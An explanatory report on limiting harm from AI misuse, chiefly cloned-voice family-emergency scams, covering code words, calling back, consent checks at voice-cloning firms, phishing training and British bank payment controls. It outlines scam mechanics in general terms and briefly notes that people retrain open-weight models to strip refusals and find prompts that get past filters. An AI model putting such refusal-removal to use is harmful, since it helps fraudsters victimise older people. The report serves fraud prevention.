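# Reducing Harm from AI Misuse by Making People Less Vulnerable

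## Two ways to reduce harm from AI misuse

People misuse artificial intelligence (AI) when they use it to harm others on purpose, for example by running phone scams in a cloned voice, making sexual images of real people without their consent, or spreading invented news. Governments, companies and families can limit the damage in two ways. Restriction at the source limits what AI systems will generate or who can use them, through measures such as refusals, filters and bans on particular tools. Vulnerability reduction lowers the harm that a given amount of misuse does, without changing the tools or who uses them, for example by teaching people to check who is really calling. It builds resilience, a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

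*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes "capability-modifying interventions" from "adaptation", and compares this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway. Jamie Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving accounted for much of the decline. The example makes adapting to AI misuse look a little easier than it is, because scammers look for ways around precautions.

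### From a phone call to lost savings

An 86-year-old woman in Philadelphia lost $6,000 after a call from someone she believed was her granddaughter. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elder fraud rises as scammers use AI* gives her case as an example of an AI-enhanced "grandparent scam".

The scam is older than the technology. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, described a large operation of this kind in *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (2026). In call centers in the Dominican Republic, an "opener" would phone an elderly American and pose as a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then called as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for money for legal fees. The callers usually told victims to give a package of cash to a rideshare driver, who did not know what was in it and delivered it to a "runner" nearby. They often tried the same victim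 again, sometimes two or three more times, with a new development in the story. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses, or about $12,500 each. English-speaking employees made the calls, and the prosecutors do not mention AI.

Voice cloning, which uses AI to produce speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording, can make the scam's opening call more convincing. A father named Schildhorn told a hearing in November 2023 about a call that seemed to come from his son: "There was no doubt in my mind that it was his voice." He learned the truth when his real son called him, according to AARP, the American organization for older people. The rest of the scam, including the fake lawyer and the cash in the car, can stay the same, which affects where a defence can intervene.

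Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI tool to the damage it causes into five stages. In a cloned-voice scam, development is when a company or research group trains a model that can copy voices. Diffusion is when the model becomes available to more people, a few of them scammers. Use is when a scammer calls a grandparent with a cloned voice. The initial harm occurs when the first step of the scammer's plan succeeds, in this case when the grandparent believes the voice and hands over the cash. Impact is the harm that follows, which can include the loss of savings, care that the family can no longer pay for, or a person who stops answering the phone. The boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of choice.

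Restricting AI at the source means limiting its development and diffusion. For example, a developer can decline to build a voice cloner, or offer one only through its own website and require proof that the speaker agreed. Bernardi and colleagues sort all later interventions into avoidance, defence and remedy.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile without changing the model, as the threat of prison does. Defence is meant to stop a scam call from working when it comes. For example, a family can agree in advance on a secret code word that a caller must give, or a bank teller can ask why an 84-year-old suddenly wants $9,000 in cash. Remedy comes after the money is gone, through a refund, an insurance payment or a compensation scheme.

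Strictly speaking, only defence and remedy count as vulnerability reduction, because they reduce the harm that a given amount of misuse does. Avoidance reduces the amount of misuse instead. For scams, most of the protection has to come from defence. Kathy Stokes of AARP's Fraud Watch Network told Fortune (2024) that police and prosecutors catch and convict relatively few scammers and that victims rarely get their money back.

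### Harm as a product of three numbers

A simple formula helps to keep these measures apart:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

It adapts the definition of risk that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) took from older safety fields. Under this definition, risk is how often someone sets off a chain of events, multiplied by how likely the chain is to run to its end and by how much harm results. The paper's full model splits the first number into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

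Suppose scammers make 10,000 calls, one call in 200 works, and each success costs the victim $12,500, the average in the Massachusetts case. The number of calls and the success rate are invented, because there is no data from scammers on failed calls. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.005 × $12,500, or $625,000. A measure that halves the chance of success saves $312,500. A second measure that halves the loss per success reduces the total to $156,250, a quarter of the original. But if cheap cloning software lets the same scammers double their calls, the loss rises to $312,500, which cancels a third of the savings from the two measures.

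The three numbers also affect one another. When fewer calls bring in money, some scammers may give up, which also lowers the number of attempts. Others may call more people or switch to victims who have taken no precautions. Shifting misuse to another tool, platform or victim when one route closes is called displacement, and it can cancel much of a measure's apparent benefit.

AI can increase every factor in the product at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to the method of Murray and colleagues, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and cyberattacks differ from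 phone scams. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that any measure aimed at one factor will be enough.

The main measures against scams, sexual images and disinformation aim at different factors:

| Measure | Factor it aims to lower | How |
|---|---|---|
| Family code words | Chance of success | An impostor cannot give the word |
| Scam training | Chance of success | The target recognizes the story |
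| Bank checks on payments | Chance of success, loss per success | A question or delay stops a payment or limits its size |
| Media literacy lessons, which teach people to judge where media come from | Chance of success | Fewer people believe a fake |
| Campaigns on sextortion, blackmail with a real or fake intimate image | Chance of success, loss per success | Victims refuse to pay and seek help sooner |
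| Destigmatization, or lowering the shame that attaches to victims | Loss per success | Exposure hurts less |
| Deadlines for platforms to remove intimate images | Loss per success | Fewer people see the image |
| Limits on image generators | Number of attempts | Fewer people can make the image |

"Success" means different things from row to row. A scam call fails if the target sees through it. A sexual deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image of a real person who did not consent, can harm that person even when every viewer knows it is fake, so better detection protects the victim much less. Loss also varies: Murray and colleagues could count cyberattack damage in dollars, but fear and humiliation have no agreed unit, so for those harms the formula is more useful for sorting protective measures than for calculating.

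### Why open-weight models weaken restriction

Restriction works best when a company runs a model on its own computers. The company can screen requests, close abusers' accounts and fix safeguards that people have learned to get around. A developer gives up nearly all of this control when it releases an open-weight model, because it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model at home. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or recall their copies.

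Voice-cloning models are already openly available. In January 2026, the Qwen Team released a family of speech models that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). In November, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released the weights and training code of a voice cloner small enough to run in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026), so a scammer can run it on a phone without an account with any provider.

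Some developers openly acknowledge that this carries risks. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists fraud and disinformation among the possible misuses of the voice cloner it describes, and urges people who build products with the model to consider watermarks, checks on the speaker's consent and limits on deployment. Once the weights are public, developers can do little more than recommend such precautions.

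Microsoft tried to go further by withdrawing a model it had already released. It published the speech model VibeVoice on August 25, 2025. On September 5, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". By then, others had saved it. A copy of *VibeVoice* is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the person who posted it thanks another user for an earlier re-upload.

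Bernardi and colleagues expect the problem to grow even without deliberate releases, because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As the price falls, a regulator would have to watch more developers, and some of them will release models without safeguards. Closed models also leak, and users find prompts that get past their filters.

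Restriction still prevents some misuse. Many people who would misuse a tool will not install software to do it, and deleting a model from a hosting site deters some of them. People disagree about how to divide effort between restriction and vulnerability reduction, and the right balance seems to depend on the kind of harm.

### What counts as evidence

Hardly anyone has checked whether vulnerability reduction works. A 2026 international scientific assessment of AI, guided by more than 100 experts, sorts resilience measures by four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it comes, as media literacy lessons try to do for fakes. Absorption keeps things running during the shock, for example when a platform stays online while detecting and labeling fakes. Recovery restores normal life afterwards, through corrections and notices to people misled by a fake. Adaptation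 changes the system so that the next shock does less damage, for instance through liability laws. One measure can serve several functions.

The experts acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on whether these measures work against harms from AI. Many are at an early stage or haven't been systematically evaluated. Resilience has a better record in fields such as disaster relief and public health, so this lack of evidence doesn't prove that the measures fail. But claims that they work need to be checked closely against what was actually measured.

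If a charity makes a video urging families to agree on a code word, the number of views is the weakest evidence that the video helped. It shows that the message reached screens, but doesn't measure any of the three numbers in the formula. A survey in which viewers say they will choose a code word, or would hang up on a suspicious caller, is somewhat better evidence. But viewers answer calmly, to someone who plainly hopes to hear those answers, and they may act differently during a scam call, which is designed to cause panic.

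Behaviour in an experiment is stronger evidence. Researchers can show the video to a randomly chosen half of a group, place harmless imitation scam calls to everyone, and count who gives in to estimate the scam's chance of success in each half. Experiments can also show that a plausible idea helps less than expected. The same experts cite a test in which warning labels on AI-made videos raised people's accuracy at spotting them from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed the fakes. Even a good experiment leaves open whether the effect lasts and whether scammers would change their script in response.

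The strongest evidence that a protective measure works is a fall in recorded losses or injuries among people who received it, compared with similar people who did not. This comparison captures the combined effect of all three factors, including any displacement within the group. Such evidence is hard to get because the records are poor. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related losses, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted, so there is no earlier year to compare. The report, which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime.

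Within that total, victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, the category that includes calls imitating a grandchild's voice. That is roughly what the Dominican call centers alone took over the life of the scheme. Either cloned-voice calls are still a small part of the problem, or most victims never report them or never learn that the voice was artificial. For investment scams, AI-related complaints account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. The gap would look the same if most of those scammers did not use AI. A campaign that teaches people to recognize cloned voices could even increase the recorded losses, because more victims would know what to report.

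A large dollar figure can also rest on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its program against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced "potential losses" by more than $500 million since 2024, meaning losses people would have suffered without the program. Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 25% in 2025, to $7.2 billion. The program may well have saved people a lot of money, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group.

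## Family code words against cloned-voice calls

Agreeing on a family code word is free and takes a few minutes. It is standard advice against cloned-voice scams, for example in ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026), which covered a Senate hearing on the subject. The advice is logically sound, but whether people follow it during a real call is much less certain. These scams also account for only a small part of the fraud losses Americans report.

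### How the call works

Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologizing. He told Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her out of the house. Over five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that when Del Mastro went to collect her daughter from a grocery store and could not find her, she phoned her and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

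A scammer first needs a recording of the relative's voice. A voicemail greeting or a public video can supply the few seconds of speech that the software needs, according to DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*, a consumer guide. Social media also shows who is whose grandchild and who is away from home. During the call, the scammer can play a prepared clip or type replies that the software immediately speaks in the copied voice. The call otherwise follows the older grandparent scam, often including a fake lawyer, and the fake relative begs the target not to tell the rest of the family. The target then sends the money by wire transfer, gift card, cryptocurrency or cash courier, all of which are hard to reverse.

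A family can interrupt this sequence before the payment if it has agreed on a code word. The target asks for the word, and if the caller can't give it, the target hangs up and phones the relative on a number she already has. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's public campaign *Human vs AI* advises families to avoid using birthdays and pet names, never to share the word online, and to practice using it.

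### Why a better clone doesn't reveal the word

Cloning software learns from recordings how a person sounds and can then say any word in that voice, including a family's code word. But the scammer has to know the code word to type it, and better software doesn't reveal it. A code word therefore stays useful as cloning improves, while listening for a flat tone or odd pauses becomes less reliable every year.

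A code word gives more protection when it is harder to guess. If a family picks one at random from 2,000 everyday nouns, a caller who gets two guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it right. If the family picks the dog's name and has posted that name on Instagram, the word gives very little protection.

Questions about family facts work on the same principle and need no preparation. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. One woman described a caller who had pretended to be her grandson. She told him that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A caller who had found one grandson's name online could have answered her. Obituaries, wedding pages and old posts reveal many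 family facts, and a frightened person may not think of a question that they don't answer.

Calling back relies on the phone network instead of a secret. Scammers can make a relative's number appear on the target's screen, but if the target then calls the real number, the call still goes to the relative's phone. Calling back therefore defeats both a fake voice and a fake caller ID without any prior agreement, and it also works when the caller claims to be from a bank. A criminal who has taken over the relative's phone number could answer the return call, but this fraud, called a SIM swap, seems to be uncommon. The FBI received 971 complaints in 2025 about SIM swaps for any purpose.

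More often, the relative doesn't pick up, as some of the older people in the focus groups pointed out. The scammer can also explain this in advance, for example by saying that a grandson is in jail without his phone. A code word is most useful in these cases because it can confirm that an emergency call from an unfamiliar number is real when the relative can't be reached by calling back.

In several well-known cases, contact with the person being impersonated ended the scam. Del Mastro phoned her daughter. Schildhorn, the father who told a hearing that he had no doubt the voice was his son's, heard from his real son. Jennifer DeStefano, whose callers demanded a ransom for her 15-year-old daughter, learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip. The BBC's *Why your family needs a secret codeword* (2026) describes a man who threatened to murder a woman's son, John, unless she brought $7,500 to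 a Walmart parking lot. John's brother reached him at a football game just in time.

Nobody in these accounts stopped the scam with a code word. But news reports are likely to miss cases where a code word worked, because a family that ends the call within seconds has little to report. Still, someone who will adopt only one habit should probably choose calling back. John's case suggests that if the caller forbids the target to hang up, somebody else can make that call.

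### Whether people can hear a clone

DFN quotes Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, as concluding that people "cannot consistently identify recordings of AI-generated voices". People would have less need of either defence if they could recognize a cloned voice by ear.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls. They wrote four short scripts, two with a threat about a bank account or taxes and two with the promise of a prize. People and AI voices each read every script in a calm and an urgent style, which made 16 clips. The 22 listeners judged correctly only 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and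 emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh"s and pauses into the human and AI versions. Listeners gave many of their wrong answers with moderate or high confidence.

The result doesn't show that people in general do worse than chance. The clips used only four voices, two human and two artificial, so one stiff human reader could have lowered the score. The artificial voices were also stock voices, not copies of anyone the listeners knew.

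People might be less likely to check a familiar voice, even though knowing what the real one sounds like might make checking easier. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defenses when a voice resembles one they know.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), listed by the German research center CISPA, reports an experiment closer to the real scam. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the volunteer's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. The participants thought it would work especially well with a family emergency, and the only immediate protection they saw was a code word.

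Seven pairs are too few to estimate how often such a call would succeed, and the interviews collected opinions about code words but did not test how well the words work. The experiment does show why a trusted number on the screen should not reassure anyone.

### Who already has a code word

Many of the 37 people in the American focus groups said they had already agreed on code words with their families, though LaRubbio and colleagues give no exact count. Others suggested asking a question only a family member could answer.

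*Enhancing Personalised Cybersecurity Guidance for Older Adults in Ireland* (Sheil, Camilleri and colleagues, 2024) describes a few older people who used a safe word to check text messages from someone claiming to be a son or daughter in trouble. One took the word from the title of a program the family had been watching. Another participant worried that scammers "can do the voice now".

Both studies involved small groups who had agreed to talk about online safety, so they are weak evidence of how common code words are among families in general. Neither tested whether a code word makes anyone less likely to pay. The National Cybersecurity Alliance calls a safe word "your best defense against AI voice scams", but its campaign page cites no trial to support this.

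### How a code word can fail

A code word stops a scam only if the family has one, the target remembers to ask for it, and asking ends the call. The share of scams it stops is therefore a product:

share stopped = share of families with a word × chance that the target asks × chance that asking ends the scam

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 30% of targeted families have a code word, half of those targets remember to ask for it, and asking stops the scam 80% of the time. Code words would then stop 12% of the calls that would otherwise have succeeded, so counting the families that have chosen a word would greatly overstate the benefit. If practice raised the chance of asking from 50% to 80%, the share stopped would rise to about 19%, even if no more families chose a word.

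The weakest point of a family code word is probably that people have to remember to ask for it. DeStefano told a Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are. Farid, who has a code word with his wife, likes the idea but says in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* that the person on the phone needs the clarity of mind to ask. He also warns that people forget a word they rarely use, and recommends that couples quiz each other now and then. LaRubbio and colleagues note that a target asks for the word only after she has begun to suspect the call, and that a better clone gives her less reason for suspicion.

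Families could make a habit of asking for the code word whenever a caller urgently requests money, however genuine the voice sounds. The National Cybersecurity Alliance offers a voice simulation, built with the nonprofit CivAI, in which an AI caller may cry or plead. This kind of practice seems more promising than a leaflet because it resembles a real scam call.

Some callers will make excuses for not knowing the word. A "grandson" can say that he hit his head and can't remember it, or that a police officer is about to take the phone. A kidnapper can refuse to let the victim speak. Del Mastro heard only a short burst of her daughter's voice, so she might not have had a chance to ask for the word. The family therefore needs a second rule, that anyone who doesn't hear the word always calls the real person. This rule is hard to follow, because a grandmother has to weigh losing a few thousand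 dollars against the thought of abandoning a child in danger.

Code words also leak. An editor at Scientific American proposed a question and answer that only her family would know, but a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they had to choose another. A scammer could also try to get the word from the target by pretending to test them first.

Ben Guarino, another editor at the magazine, uses a stronger version with his brother. Both have an authenticator app that shows the same regularly changing six-digit code on their phones. One brother asks for "your number", the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three, so each proves his identity to the other. An impostor has one chance in 1,000 of guessing three digits, and old codes don't work. But the method fails when a relative really has lost his phone, and it would be hard for an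 84-year-old to use.

Even a well-kept family code word doesn't help when the caller isn't imitating a relative. In AP-NORC's June 2026 poll, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), the most common scam attempts concerned package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. Training people to recognize scams in general, and having banks question or delay payments, cover more of these cases.

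Suspicion can also cause harm. Some older people in both countries had learned to ignore unknown numbers and so missed important calls, including urgent medical notifications in the American group. An Irish participant mistook a real message from his bank for a scam, and the bank blocked his card. With code words, the harmful mistake would be refusing to help a grandchild who really is in trouble but has forgotten the word. Calling the grandchild back makes that less likely.

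### A trial that would settle the question

A good trial would recruit older people, each with a younger relative, and randomly assign the pairs to three groups. The first group would get general advice about scams. The second would also choose a code word and practice using it. The third would practice hanging up and calling back instead. The younger relatives would consent to having their voices cloned, and the older people would agree to an unannounced security test within the following year.

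Some months later, the researchers would phone each older person in a cloned version of the relative's voice, tell a story and ask for money, and end the call as soon as the person agreed or refused. They would record whether the person asked for the code word and how they responded if the caller made an excuse for not knowing it. Repeating the calls after a year would show how many people had forgotten the word. The real relatives should also make some calls from unfamiliar numbers, to test whether the older people reject genuine calls too.

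Such a trial is feasible. If 20% of the people with only general advice agreed to pay, about 200 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. The harder problem is ethical, because the call has to frighten people a little to be realistic. The researchers would need to exclude anyone the call could seriously harm, and explain the test to participants immediately afterwards.

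The trial would measure the chance that a call succeeds, but not real losses, which are too rare for a study of this size. If one family in 1,000 lost money to such a call each year, detecting a drop of half would take about 47,000 families in each group. The trial also couldn't show how scammers would respond if code words became common. They might write better excuses or switch to posing as banks.

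### How much money these calls take

The FBI counts a loss as AI-related if the complaint mentions AI at all, so its 2025 total of $893 million includes losses reported by people who only suspected that AI was involved.

It is unclear whether the FBI's figure of about $5 million for family-distress scams covers all such scams or only those that used AI. The FBI writes that victims "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams", just after giving a $19 million total for romance and confidence scams with a likely link to AI. DFN takes the figure to cover only scams that used AI and calls the losses "confirmed", though the FBI says only that victims claimed them.

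The previous year's figures somewhat support the second reading. In 2024, emergency calls to grandparents led to $2.7 million in reported losses, according to My Central Oregon's *Seniors lost $4.8 billion to scammers in 2024*. The FBI had no AI category then, so that total doesn't separate cloned voices from ordinary actors. If the 2025 figure counts the same thing, losses nearly doubled in a year, but an unknown part of the $5 million didn't involve cloning.

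The FBI may count fake kidnapping calls like Del Mastro's as extortion, because it assigns each complaint to one type of crime and its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm. But losses from all AI-related extortion came to only $2.9 million. Even if fake kidnappings accounted for all of that, the combined total would be about $8 million, less than 1% of AI-related losses.

Many scams surely go unreported. FBI officials said in 2025 that some victims are too embarrassed to come forward, as My Central Oregon reported. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total for all internet crime. It found AI or a deepfake in 12% of the scams that respondents described, while only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mention AI. But even if victims reported only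 a tenth of their losses to distress scams, the real total would be around $50 million, still far below the $632 million in reported AI-related investment losses.

Surveys that ask people whether they have heard a cloned voice are less useful, because people who can't tell a clone from a human can't accurately report hearing one. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, cites a survey by the call-screening company Hiya in which one in four Americans, which would be more than 60 million adults, said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. But the FBI received only 626 AI-related complaints about romance and confidence scams, the category that includes grandparent calls. Either most of the calls in the survey failed, or many were ordinary robocalls.

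Code words are therefore a minor measure for a national government trying to reduce fraud losses. They still make sense for a family because they take so little effort, and because the dollar figures don't include the distress of a parent who spends hours believing that a child is about to die.

The same habits might save more money at work. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had suspected phishing at first, but the familiar faces and voices persuaded him. Calling the chief financial officer on a known number could have prevented the loss, which was about five times the FBI's figure for a whole year of distress scams.

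### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

Companies that sell voice cloning could stop some of these scams earlier by making sure that the speaker has consented. In March 2025, the American organization Consumer Reports published an assessment of six popular products. As Arshad recounts, its researchers had no trouble copying a voice from public recordings with four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. The only safeguard at these four was a box that users ticked to declare that the law allowed them to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI put more obstacles in the way of people who lacked the speaker's consent.

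A tick box confirming the speaker's consent stops almost nobody who intends to commit fraud. A voice-cloning company could instead require the speaker to read aloud a sentence chosen on the spot, which a scammer with only a TikTok clip can't easily supply. The company would lose some customers, and honest users would spend about a minute on the check. But it would protect people who have never heard of voice cloning, whereas a code word protects only those who prepare and leaves the work to the people scammers target.

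The weakness of consent checks is that scammers can switch to another tool. In early 2025, a scammer whom Descript turned away could go to any of the four companies that only asked users to tick a box. Even if all six companies had adopted strict checks, an organized call center could install an openly available voice cloner once and use it for thousands of calls.

Consent checks also don't cover every artificial voice. Bhatti and colleagues made their eight AI scam clips with PlayHT's stock voices, which don't imitate any victim's relative. But when scammers do copy a real person, a consent check can help prevent frauds that a code word can't. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives to win people's trust. Victims share no code word with these people and have no private number to call them back on.

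## Scam training and bank checks on payments

Bank customers can avoid a scam by recognizing it, and banks can stop the payment when customers don't. Most of the evidence on both approaches concerns fraud in general, because official figures rarely separate scams that used AI. The evidence on bank checks applies better to AI-made fraud than the evidence on training does. People trained to spot scams have to notice something wrong with a message or a voice, which AI makes harder. Banks can check the amount, the receiving account and the customer's usual habits, which look the same whether or not the voice on the phone was real.

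### Phishing training at a hospital system

The largest trials of scam training test employees on phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. An employer can send everyone a harmless imitation and count the clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organization randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a fake phishing link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or with interactive questions, and either general or about the email that had fooled them.

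Employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. A separate compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it.

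The researchers give two reasons for the weak result. First, employees saw the training page only after clicking, and about 10% clicked in a typical test, so most learned nothing from it. Second, those who reached the page mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed the material in fewer than a quarter of visits. A third of users closed the page at once, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams*. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. The trial is strong evidence against training as employers usually deliver it, but less so against lessons that people complete.

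Other trials are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, employees who received training after clicking later failed more often than those who received none. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight benefit, but an email that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. Much of the value of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. Interviews in the follow-up also suggested that training can make employees overconfident.

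These trials may understate what training can do against a scam call, because sending away one's savings usually takes longer than clicking a link and leaves more time for doubt. But the gap between the weakest and strongest emails is a bad sign for training against AI-made fraud, because a scammer who uses a language model to turn a poor email into a good one could gain far more than the 1.7 points that training takes away.

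### Fraud education that did help

Lessons for the general public have worked better, at least for a while. In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) gave short online lessons, in video or text, to a representative sample of American adults. The lessons made people less susceptible to fraud, but the effect faded, and it lasted three months only among people who received a reminder. This was a survey experiment, so participants were under no pressure to pay.

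An older experiment came closer to a real scam call. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a review of such studies, describes how volunteers phoned 895 people whom the U.S. Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some about the type of fraud they would later be tested on, warned others about a different type, and asked a control group questions about television. Two or four weeks later, the participants received a second call with a mock fraud. Both warnings made people less likely to fall for it. Those warned about that exact fraud were more likely to refuse outright, but their warning seemed to lose its effect over time, while the effect of the other warning lasted better.

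Everyone in these experiments received the lesson, whereas at UC San Diego Health only people who clicked did, which may explain part of the difference. The fading is a problem for any campaign that reaches people only once. Lessons can also make people suspicious of honest offers. Kubilay and colleagues, who studied a brief scam lesson in Kenya, argue that people who can't recognize fraud may stay out of the market, so they tested whether people could tell scams from genuine offers.

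If warnings fade within weeks, the best time to give one is just before the money leaves, and the bank knows when that is.

### How a bank can interrupt a payment

British banks call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud when a scammer tricks a customer into sending the money herself. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts 248,070 cases in 2025, with an average loss of about £2,300.

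The simplest check compares names. Before a transfer goes through, Britain's Confirmation of Payee system tells customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. Suppose a scammer uses a clone of a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, payable to a law firm. If the account belongs to a money mule, such as a student who lets criminals use his account, the bank will report a mismatch. A careful scammer can avoid the mismatch by giving the student's real name and calling him the lawyer's assistant.

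Name checks do little when the victim knows whose account she is paying and is misled only about what she will get. UK Finance separates these cases from scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine recipient, such as a solicitor or the customer's own bank. In 2025, losses to three of the four types of redirection scam fell to their lowest since 2020, while losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all reached record highs, together rising 35% to £437 million. UK Finance says that a customer who trusts an investment firm will probably ignore warnings, and that such scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. Some criminals may also have moved to these scams because name checks work against redirection scams.

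A call in a relative's AI-cloned voice resembles the impersonation scams that British banks have become better at stopping. But most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI come from investment scams, against which bank checks are weakest.

A delay can help when an on-screen warning does not. The bank holds a risky payment while a trained employee phones the customer and tries to talk it through with her. British banks call this "breaking the spell". The pause also gives her time to reach the grandson. In branches, a scheme called the Banking Protocol trains staff to call the police when a customer seems to be paying under a scammer's influence. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to the bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. UK Finance credits the scheme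 with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025, though this figure assumes that the customers would otherwise have paid.

Scammers also pose as banks. Major retail banks in Singapore now send a notification through their app whenever they phone a customer, so customers can tell real calls from fake ones. The notification serves the same purpose as a code word, and customers don't have to remember anything, although they still have to notice when the notification is missing.

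Criminals can also use AI against banks' checks. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes and fake selfies to get past identity checks when opening accounts. If that becomes easy, scammers will have more accounts to receive stolen money, in whatever names they need.

### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most victims of APP fraud, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, refuse customers who did not take enough care, and limit repayment to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The rules don't cover payments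 abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Repaying victims moves the loss to the banks, and the scammer keeps the money. Total losses fall only if banks respond by stopping more scams. Receiving banks used to pay almost nothing towards refunds, so they had little financial reason to look for mule accounts, but now each mule account costs them money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that this incentive seems to have worked. In the first year of the rules, the value of scams sent over Britain's main instant-payment network was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. One firm told the evaluators that its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the new costs. It began holding risky payments and watching incoming ones more closely, and its losses were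 about 50% lower than it had forecast.

The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Its main argument is that fraud fell most where the incentive was strongest. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five firms with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%. This is suggestive, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve the next year whatever the rules are. More firms also adopted name checks in October 2023 and October 2024, which could account for part of the fall.

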